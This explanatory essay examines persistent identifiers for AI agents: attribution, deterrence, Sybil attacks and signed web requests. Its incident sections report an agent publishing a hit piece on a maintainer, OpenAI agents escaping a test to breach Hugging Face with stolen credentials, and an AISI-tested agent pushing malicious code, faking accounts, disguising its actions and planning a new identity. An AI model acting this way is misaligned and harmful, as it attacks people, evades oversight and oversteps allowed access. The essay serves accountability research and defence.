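# Persistent identifiers for AI agents: accountability and anonymity

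## What an agent identifier is and how it could deter misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step human direction. A persistent identifier is a name that an agent keeps across interactions, so that a website, bank or investigator can link its current actions to its past ones. A cryptographic key usually protects the name from impostors. In some schemes, the name is also linked to the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who may be legally responsible for its actions.

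Agents can already make purchases, send emails and run code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observed that when an agent causes harm, an investigator needs to learn which system did it and under whose authority. Supporters hope that identifiers would deter fraud, spam and automated harassment by making them easier to trace. Critics worry that identifiers would also expose people who use agents honestly, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. Few trials have tested identifiers on agents, so most of the evidence on whether persistent identifiers deter misuse comes from older systems, such as signed email, signed phone calls and the checks that banks run on their customers.

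### Instances, identifiers and attributes

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out a vocabulary for agent identifiers, starting with the instance, which is one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Regenerating a reply creates a new instance, because the two continuations no longer affect each other. Instances are defined this narrowly because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, either because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one by planting commands in text that it reads (a "prompt injection"). If one of them places a fraudulent order, the model's name does not help much in finding out which instance it was.

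Chan and colleagues define an identifier as a unique string that refers to an instance. An attribute is any information about the instance, such as its past incidents, its safety test results, the company that runs it for users (its deployer), or the other instances that created it. An ID contains the identifier along with the attributes or links to them. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which means little by itself but lets a regulator look up that plane's maintenance history.

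An agent cannot build much of a reputation if its identifier lasts for only one chat session. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer should keep the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, and should link the ID of any new instance to those of its ancestors. They concede that a user could paste the old conversation into a new session, which would break the link.

### What a signature proves

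Anyone can copy an identifier string, but public-key signatures make it hard to misuse. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. To sign a message, the software combines the message with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to the message, and producing a signature that passes this check is infeasible without the private key.

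A toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, shows how the two keys work together. Suppose the public key is the pair (3, 33) and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5", the check would fail. A forger could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor.

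A valid signature authenticates a message by showing that the holder of a particular private key sent it, but it doesn't establish whether the holder is honest. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) expects the identity systems now being built for agents to have the same limit, showing a website who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

Chan and colleagues describe three threats that an ID system has to withstand:

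- **Tampering.** An attacker alters an ID on its way from its author to the service, meaning the website, platform or bank that the agent deals with. The encryption that already protects ordinary web connections takes care of this.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker writes a false ID and passes it off as the work of a reputable author, say a well-known deployer. If real authors sign their IDs, the forgery fails the check.
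- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different instance, so that a spamming agent wears the name tag of a well-behaved shopping agent. The author's signature is no help here, because the ID really is the author's. The system also needs a binding, a checkable link, between the ID and each thing the instance sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed claims of origin to content, as one model.

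A system that handles all three can still mislead, since the service has to trust whoever wrote the ID. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI as an example of a careless author because, as of April 2024, it had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published safety document. A system that handles the three badly may be worse than none, because a spammer who operates under a stranger's ID shifts the blame onto the stranger, who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

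They accordingly recommend only "limited experimentation", concentrated where an agent can do the most damage, such as large financial transactions and contact with people. A service might slow down agents that present no ID but should still let them in. They give several reasons for caution. Users who run agents on their own hardware have no deployer to issue them an ID. A database that links IDs to user accounts would attract thieves and overreaching governments. And if trusted agents come to deal only with one another, people may have no real choice about using an ID.

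### From an action to a culprit

Attribution means tracing a harmful act to the person or organisation responsible for it. A signature is a starting point, but four separate links must be established before anyone faces a penalty.

- **Action to key.** The service must have received a signed request and kept it. If the agent signed nothing, the trail stops here.
- **Key to agent.** Someone must be able to say which agent used the key. Keys leak, and an operator can change the software behind one. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds up a good reputation and then quietly swaps in a malicious model. A digital fingerprint of the model cannot single out the agent either, since every copy of the same release shares it.
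- **Agent to principal.** A deployer's account records may supply this link, or a credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer who checked. Ramil and colleagues would have a human owner sign a time-limited delegation that names the agent and what it may do. A straw principal breaks the link: a real person whose verified identity someone else bought, borrowed or stole.
- **Principal to a culprit whom the law can reach.** If an attacker hijacked the agent, the principal is another victim. If the principal is guilty, they may live in a country that does not cooperate, or the loss may be too small for any police force to pursue.

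Chan and colleagues describe a case in which most of this works. A user starts an agent to run scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, police take those IDs to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant, and follow the ancestor links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that police could often find the user anyway by asking internet providers to trace network addresses, so on a conservative view the IDs only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that issue no IDs.

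The kind of name an identifier leads to also matters. A label that says "this is a bot" may help people decide what to believe in a conversation, but it doesn't distinguish one bot from another, so it can't be used to build up a record of a bot's conduct. A pseudonym is a lasting name that does not reveal who its holder is. It lets a service remember past conduct, give good customers more freedom and shut out bad ones, all without knowing who they are. A proposal of August 2026 would go further and give an agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that services could not match their records. A court, however, needs a person or a company. People who argue about "identifying agents" often mean different kinds of name, and much more privacy is lost with a legal name than with a bot label.

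### When an identifier deters

Punishment deters an offender who weighs costs and benefits when

p × penalty > gain,

where p is the probability that the offence ends in the penalty. Since all four links must hold, p is their product, with each probability taken on the assumption that the earlier links held. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a harmful action leads to a key 90% of the time, the key to an agent 80% of the time, the agent to its true principal 70% of the time, and the principal to a culprit who actually pays 10% of the time. Then p = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.05, and a $10,000 penalty weighs about $504 in the offender's calculation. A fraud that brings in $600 is still worth committing.

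With these figures, better cryptography would increase the effective penalty much less than a better chance of reaching the culprit. Perfect signing would raise the 0.9 to 1 and the penalty to $560. Doubling the chance of reaching the culprit, from 10% to 20%, would raise the penalty to $1,008, but that depends on police time, treaties and courts.

A worse problem with using 0.9 is that signing isn't random, because offenders choose whether to sign. If a service accepts unsigned agents on equal terms, honest operators will sign but fraudsters won't. Then 90% of all agent traffic could carry a signature while almost none of the harmful traffic does. The action-to-key factor for fraudsters would be close to zero, and since the factors multiply, p would be close to zero too, however strong the other links are.

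A service can refuse unsigned agents only if it can tell that it is dealing with an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing by Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends roughly this approach to public services and established businesses, with the rule "No signature, no entry." But it also warns that while some cloud-based agents now sign their web requests, others will work through the customer's ordinary browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. A service that cannot tell them apart must either let the agent through or demand identification from human visitors too. Loosemore's answer is to limit the action as well, with measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. These protect the service whether a person or an agent is acting.

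Blocking works differently. Nobody has to find the culprit; the service only has to recognise a bad identifier and refuse it. This deters when

cost of a new identifier > what the identifier earns before the service blocks it.

Suppose a spammer sends 2,000 messages before being blocked and earns a tenth of a cent on each, for a total of $2 (the numbers are again illustrative). The spammer loses money if a replacement identifier costs $3, but blocking is only a nuisance if replacements are free. Faster detection also helps. If the service blocks the spammer after 200 messages, the spammer earns only 20 cents, so any identifier that costs more than that makes the spam unprofitable.

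Blocking needs only a pseudonym, so it intrudes on privacy much less than the other approach. It suits spam, where each message earns almost nothing. It does far less against a fraud that takes $5,000 from a single victim, because no plausible registration fee comes near that sum. Neither calculation fits harassment well, because the harasser's gain is not money. Slower treatment for agents without IDs, which Chan and colleagues suggest, would likewise hinder someone who needs to send a million messages but barely affect someone who needs to send three.

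### The price of a fresh start

The blocking condition depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new name. Economists studied this problem well before there were AI agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked what happens to cooperation among strangers when anyone can drop a bad reputation by registering again.

The model is a repeated game. In each period, players are paired at random and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, each earns 0. After every period, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by an equal number of newcomers. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but not who is behind it, and a player who takes a new identifier looks exactly like a newcomer.

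When identifiers are fixed, a simple rule sustains full cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. The rule fails if identifiers are free to replace, because a player can cheat, collect 2 instead of 1, then re-register and be treated as a newcomer. Players could threaten to end all cooperation for good after a single defection. That works in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for the whole community.

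A convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" does survive. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is sometimes allowed to defect. If α = 0.1, the average player stays for ten periods, and in a large population with few mistakes, established players need to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. At that rate, the expected loss from starting again as a newcomer equals the one extra unit that a cheat gains. Friedman and Resnick point to the same convention in real markets. New sellers on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices, and among traders of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send first.

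Their main result is that no stable arrangement can do much better. With free identifiers, a large population and a small but steady rate of mistakes, the average payoff can reach at most 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when identifiers are fixed. This limit is about 0.95 for α = 0.1 and about 0.86 for α = 0.25, where turnover is faster. The loss falls on newcomers who did nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them apart from offenders who have just changed their names.

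This applies to agents rather directly, and arguably uncomfortably so, because agents turn over quickly and new names are easy to get.

Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. If they are right, services will have to treat unknown agents with suspicion, and honest users with new agents will face the same slow service and low limits that keep spammers from starting over with a new identifier.

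Friedman and Resnick consider two solutions. An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets everyone trust newcomers, but a fee high enough to restrain the rich shuts out the poor. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each community without learning which pseudonym it certified. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer cannot read. A player who uses such a pseudonym has in effect promised not to return under another, so players can again cooperate fully without revealing their legal identities. The intermediary does need to know that the same person has not applied twice.

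### One actor, many names

That requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied computer networks that guard against a bad machine by spreading work over several machines. This protection fails if one machine poses as many, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. Douceur suggests a digest of a public key as a natural form for an identity. Such an identity is lasting and unforgeable, but signatures do not prevent the attack because one actor can generate as many keys as it likes.

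Without a trusted authority, a participant can test strangers directly by demanding something that a single machine could not do for many identities at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but almost none to check. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still pass as ρ participants. A service that wants to admit an agent on a cheap phone must therefore accept that someone with a thousand phones' worth of computing power can appear as a thousand agents. Unless the service tests all agents simultaneously, the attacker can appear as any number of them by solving the puzzles one after another.

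Letting existing members vouch for new ones works no better. If q members can admit a new one by vouching for it, attackers who control q identities can admit any number of false ones. False agents could also corrupt the reputations in Friedman and Resnick's game by trading with one another and praising every deal. The game rules this out by assuming that the public history is accurate.

Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a distinct party, although that authority may be implicit, such as the body that hands out network addresses. *SybilGuard* (2008), a paper on defences, notes that requiring a social security or driver's licence number at registration makes the attack much harder. This requirement also ties every name to a government document, which pseudonyms were supposed to avoid. It does not solve the problem of the straw principal,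 because an authority that certifies one identifier per person cannot easily stop people from renting theirs out.

### Who is asking for what

Researchers mostly want traceability in proportion to the risk. Chan and colleagues would still allow agents without IDs, while *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Traceable Identity" second among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Identity vendors, who have a product to sell, want more. In Forcepoint's podcast *Autonomous Agents Need a Verified Identity with Rosalyn Curato* (2026), Curato, of the identity company Vouched, argues that every agent needs a verified identity tied to a real human, which would rule out anonymous agents. The columnist John Thornhill expects something similar to spread from banking to every individual and business, in The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026). Doug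 Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, has called for "a common identity system" that covers agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), though his concern is access to data inside government, not conduct on the open web. China is building a national identity layer for agents. On the privacy side, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks, after a meeting of the internet's main standards body, why anyone wants to identify agents and what it would mean for the people they act for.

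Little evidence from agents themselves supports any of these positions. The International AI Safety Report, a research review whose advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, covered verifiable digital identities, identifiers for single instances, and permission systems that log what an agent does in its November 2025 update. Its latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues judged that these frameworks were in their early stages and that it was "too early to assess" whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They said any real deployment would have to solve the problems of implementation costs, fit with existing systems, and resistance to tampering and circumvention.

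## The anonymous agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its developers submit and review code on the website GitHub. On Tuesday 10 February 2026, Shambaugh closed a proposed code change from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. The change offered a minor speed improvement. The next day, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, a personal attack on Shambaugh appeared online. The blog post, about 1,100 words long with his name in the title, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The account posted a link to it under the closed proposal.

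The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that he rejected the code because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, and because he had written up the task as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, reported that the agent then posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

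Nobody said the agent was theirs. Shambaugh knew its account name, its website and almost everything it had done on GitHub, but he didn't know whom to ask to switch it off.

### What the activity log showed

Shambaugh asked readers how to study the agent's habits, and one reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its public GitHub activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, since a person would have had to sleep.

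The log is much weaker evidence about who wanted the attack. It would look the same if an operator had typed a single instruction and left the agent to carry it out. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well launch such an attack unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do so is also trivial. The log didn't show where the operator lived either. Shambaugh plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the chart mostly reflected when American users were active. The agent's own statements didn't help, since in one comment it claimed both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

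That left two explanations. Either the operator had told the agent to retaliate, in a prompt or in the "soul" document that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality, or the behaviour had emerged from innocent instructions, perhaps because the agent can rewrite that document. Shambaugh thought the answer mattered less than many people supposed, since both possibilities are bad. But it matters a lot for accountability, because a court would probably treat an operator who used an agent to harass someone differently from one who left it running unattended.

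### An operator without a name

Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they liked, provided they sent him a unique key and then posted the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do both, so this improvised test would authenticate a pseudonym and weed out pranksters without revealing who anyone was.

The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and apologised. Their statement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The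 operator supervised it mostly through one-line messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not".) They didn't explain why they kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Their account is hard to check, and it comes from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in seeming careless rather than malicious.

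Shambaugh obtained redress mostly through his own efforts. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a rebuttal, and he considered himself unusually well prepared because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and had frozen his credit reports. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. Going public also came "at tremendous cost to his privacy", according to a profile by the Casualty Actuarial Society, while the operator kept their own privacy.

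Shambaugh had a better outcome with a news site. Ars Technica's article about the affair attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as an example of reputation working as it should, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a good name to lose.

### Where the trail broke

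The first of the four links in the attribution chain, from action to key, held without any special cryptography because the GitHub login served as the key. The same account submitted the code, hosted the blog and posted the link to the blog post, and GitHub kept a public log of most of this activity. The link from key to agent was weaker, because one account name covered several companies' models, a personality file that the agent could rewrite and possibly, at times, a human at the keyboard. This didn't matter much to Shambaugh because he was looking for a person.

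Tracing failed at the third link, from agent to principal. GitHub presumably held an email address and some network addresses, and each commercial model provider presumably had a paying customer on file. But different companies held these records, and Shambaugh had no power to demand them. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a platform to hand over its records. That takes money and time, and it reveals only what the operator chose to enter when signing up.

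The fourth link was never tested. If Shambaugh had learned the operator's name, he would still have had to show that the operator was liable for a post they say they neither ordered nor read.

### What a signed identifier would have added

The agent already had a persistent pseudonym. A signature on the blog post would have proved that the account holder published it, which hardly anyone doubted. It would have helped against impostors, for example if a prankster had opened a second MJ Rathbun account to post something worse. But Shambaugh lacked a credential binding the agent to its operator.

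It is unclear who could have required the agent to have an identifier. Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse code from agents without a credential, but they had already refused this agent's code, and that refusal set off the attack. OpenClaw's developers give their software away and have little control over who runs it. A model provider could verify its customers, but this operator used several providers and could have switched to a model running on a private machine.

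GitHub is the strongest candidate, since it supplied both the account and the web hosting. It could require every agent account to show a credential from an issuer that knows who the principal is, and suspend accounts that don't. But the attack needed only a web page, so an agent that GitHub turned away could have published the same 1,100 words elsewhere. It would probably have reached fewer readers without the link under the closed proposal.

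The operator of a self-hosted agent probably would not have chosen to give it a credential. Chan and colleagues had noted that such agents have no deployer to issue them an ID, and this operator had taken some trouble to keep the agent's accounts separate from their own. Under a GitHub rule, the operator could have registered the agent or passed it off as a person. Passing it off is easy, and a human-looking profile might have got the agent's code reviewed. A reader of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that he had closed the proposal after reading on the agent's own website that it was not a real person.

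An identifier might still have helped here. If the operator's account is true, they were careless, and careless people are easier to influence than determined ones. An operator who knew that a court could trace the agent to them might have read its blog posts before they were published. A contact address for the principal, a much weaker measure, might also have helped. GitHub could have passed messages along without revealing either side's name, and Shambaugh could have asked the operator on the first day to stop the agent instead of appealing to the public. But the operator had told the agent "dont ask me" and might have ignored him too.

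Shambaugh wants more than a contact address. He calls for rules on AI identification, operator liability and the traceability of ownership, which platforms would be obliged to enforce. He worries that one person with a hundred such agents could target thousands of people. A contact address would not stop that person, and a mandatory credential would help only on platforms that can recognise an agent when it doesn't present one.

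### Two incidents where the operator was a laboratory

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The agents were OpenAI's and had got out of an internal test. OpenAI didn't know this either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI's technical report says the two companies matched their evidence on 20 July, nine days after the compromise began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Staff following up an alert on OpenAI's own network found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced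 two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the third-party account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. The agents had been using the credentials of real Hugging Face users, so anyone who relied on those names to identify the attacker would have blamed the wrong people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had access to the open internet. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. AISI (2026) reported in an October follow-up that the agent created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless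 and considered taking on a new identity. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July, found the run responsible and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI traced the activity to its agent through its own records, which the maintainer could not have seen.

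### When the agent does the hiding

MJ Rathbun's operator hid, but the agent kept one name throughout and stated openly what it was. In AISI's test, the principal had nothing to hide, but the agent made up false names without being told to deceive anyone. Most of the worst behaviour came from a single run, though Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The incident shows that an agent can behave this way, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would, because AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

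An agent that can open an ordinary account can act without its identifier. The fake accounts were a small Sybil attack, aimed at one maintainer's judgement rather than at a computer network. AISI also found several agents using the same accounts. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A GitHub reputation score for any of those accounts would have combined the conduct of several agents.

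Principals can make hiding harder by keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach. A gateway at the edge of the operator's network could sign every outgoing request, whatever the agent does, if it also blocks any traffic it cannot read. This would have been more likely to work at AISI, where the agents did not try to break out of their test environment, than at OpenAI, where they got around the network controls. Services could also require a credential that only a real person can obtain for each new account. An agent cannot invent such a credential, but it might find somebody else's, as OpenAI's agents found other people's login details.

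Deterrence is harder still, because a penalty influences whoever expects to bear it, and the agent doesn't bear it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the AISI scenario in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. If knowing about the harm doesn't reliably stop an agent, there is little reason to expect that a traceable name would. Identifiers would have to give the principal a reason to test and contain its agents more carefully. OpenAI and AISI already had strong reasons to do that, and their agents got loose on the internet anyway. Both organisations did keep detailed logs and publicly owned up within about a week of discovering what had happened. MJ Rathbun's operator also owned up, but only under a pseudonym, and Shambaugh could not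 make them do more.

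## Signed requests from web and shopping agents

MJ Rathbun's website identified MJ Rathbun as an AI agent, but nobody could find its principal. An online shop, by contrast, often has its logged-in customers' names, addresses and card numbers, but can't tell whether a customer or the customer's agent is clicking the buttons. Some agent companies now attach a cryptographic signature to each request their agents send, which lets a website check where the request came from.

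### Names that are easy to copy

A browser or other program that requests a web page usually sends a line of text describing itself, called the user-agent string. The program writes this line itself and the site cannot check it, so a spammer can copy a well-known company's string in seconds. Honest agents also have reasons to describe themselves misleadingly. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent driving a copy of the Chromium browser may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

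Network (IP) addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address in the request. An operator can publish the range of addresses that its agents use, and a site can check each visitor against the list. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, so the published addresses belong to the cloud company and reveal little about who is renting them. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. The list doesn't help with an agent that runs on the customer's laptop, because the agent shares the customer's address. Sites can also look up the name registered for an address, but this has operational problems, according to the minutes of a July 2025 session at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

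An agent could instead agree on a password with every site it visits. That works for a few business partners but not for the whole web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces these checks with public-key signatures. It is a set of rules for applying HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard also known as RFC 9421, to automated traffic. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their delivery, and Major works at Google. Their September 2026 draft describes roughly these steps:

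1. The agent's operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, the key directory, at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software writes out a short text listing the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These must include the site's name and the address of the key directory.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and adds the result to the request.
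4. The first time a site meets this operator, it fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy.
5. The site rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key.

Here is an invented request from a shopping agent, with the long codes shortened:

```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: ExampleShopper/1.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
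Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472300;
    keyid="b7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k3Zp...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` | The agent wants the page for kettle 42 at shop.example. |
| `User-Agent` | The old-style description, which anyone can copy. This signature doesn't cover it. |
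| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the operator publishes its keys. |
| The list in brackets | What the signature covers: the site's name, the page and the operator's domain. |
| `created` and `expires` | The signature is valid from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, so the site knows which key to use. |
| `tag` | The purpose of the signature. |
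| `Signature` | The signature itself. |

The operator decides how much of the request the agent's signature covers. The agent in this example signed the page as well as the site's name, which the draft recommends but doesn't require. A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Someone who captured such a request to view a kettle could reuse its signature on a request to order one. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, but companies that relay traffic for the site do see it. Even a signature that covers the page leaves out the body of the request, where an order form's contents would go, unless the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too.

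Careless signature checking can also defeat the scheme. According to IETF minutes (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned of impersonation at a November 2025 meeting because anyone can host anyone else's public key. The September draft describes a related attack, in which an attacker first signs an honest-looking request under their own domain so that the site stores their key. The attacker then sends a second request that names a famous company's domain but is signed with the same key. A site that looks up keys by fingerprint alone will find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company can't notice, because the site never fetches the company's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the domain that published it.

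The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so an operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. If sites keep copies for a day, they may accept the thief's signatures for up to a day after the deletion.

### What the signature leaves out

The web address in a signed request usually belongs to the company that runs the agent. Thousands of users' agents may sign with the same key, so the signature doesn't identify the user or the instance of the agent. Meunier and Major intend this, and they warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track.

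A shop that blocks an agent company's identifier turns away honest visits along with fraudulent ones. Suppose a company's agents visit a shop 100,000 times a day and 50 of those visits are attempted frauds (the numbers are invented). Blocking the identifier would stop the 50 frauds but also turn away 99,950 honest visits. Few shops would do that to a large agent company, though they might do it to a small one.

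Cloudflare now has a partial remedy. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code computed from another value, so the shop can recognise a returning fraudster without learning their name. The fraudster could still start again by opening a new account with the agent company, which may cost nothing. If the code were the same at every shop, it would also let shops track honest users.

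An operator can escape a bad record even more simply by abandoning one web address and setting up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents this, and they say the protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A new domain name costs perhaps ten dollars a year, and some hosting companies offer free subdomains. Under the blocking condition, that price is enough to discourage a spammer who earns $2 per identifier, but only if the spammer has to buy a domain and the site has some reason to turn unknown signers away.

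The signature identifies a company that a victim can ask who was behind a request. The company may have account records that lead to the principal, but the protocol doesn't require it to keep these records or verify them. To address this, vendors of know-your-agent schemes propose adding verified identities.

### Proof that the customer agreed

A shop that takes an order from an agent also needs to know whether the customer approved it. Otherwise the customer can dispute the charge, and the shop may lose both the goods and the money. Two payment schemes add evidence of the customer's consent.

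Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, building on Web Bot Auth. An approved agent signs its requests with a key that Visa has on file, so the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent. A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a one-time number prevents anyone from reusing the signature. The agent can also send signed details that help the shop recognise an existing customer and take the payment.

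Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, relies more on the customer's own signature. It centres on the "mandate", a signed record of what the customer authorised. If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket, the customer approves them, and the customer's device signs too. If the customer wants the agent to buy later, they sign limits in advance, such as "a steel kettle, under $60, before Friday". The bank or card network also receives a record that an agent took part. If a hijacked agent tries to buy a $900 phone, the purchase won't match the mandate, and the shop or bank has grounds to refuse it.

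A signed mandate is much better evidence about a particular purchase than a company's signature on a web request, but it can't show that the shop is honest. An agent fooled by a fake shop can produce a valid mandate for a kettle that never arrives. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone can also sign mandates. Neither scheme helps much against spam and harassment, because they involve no purchase.

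### Names that others can look up

With Web Bot Auth, a site learns the operator's address when the agent arrives. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is more like a directory that others consult before making contact. Security researchers proposed it in 2025 and modeled it on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. The domain seller GoDaddy has since built a version. An operator registers a name for an agent under a domain the operator controls. Another agent can look up the name, find out where to connect and get a certificate to check that it has reached the right software.

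An ANS name can identify a particular agent and version rather than just a company, which could help an investigator find out what software was running when something went wrong. Like the other schemes, though, the name mainly proves control of a domain. Domain sellers know who paid, but buyers can hide their details behind privacy services or give false ones.

### How many agents identify themselves

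The best count comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates, all 30 publicly available by the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other researcher checked each entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only 4 of the 30 had substantive comments.

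Of the 30 agents:

- 21 had no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are AI.
- 7 published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges.
- 6 used browser-like user-agent strings and home or local network addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's.
- 1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

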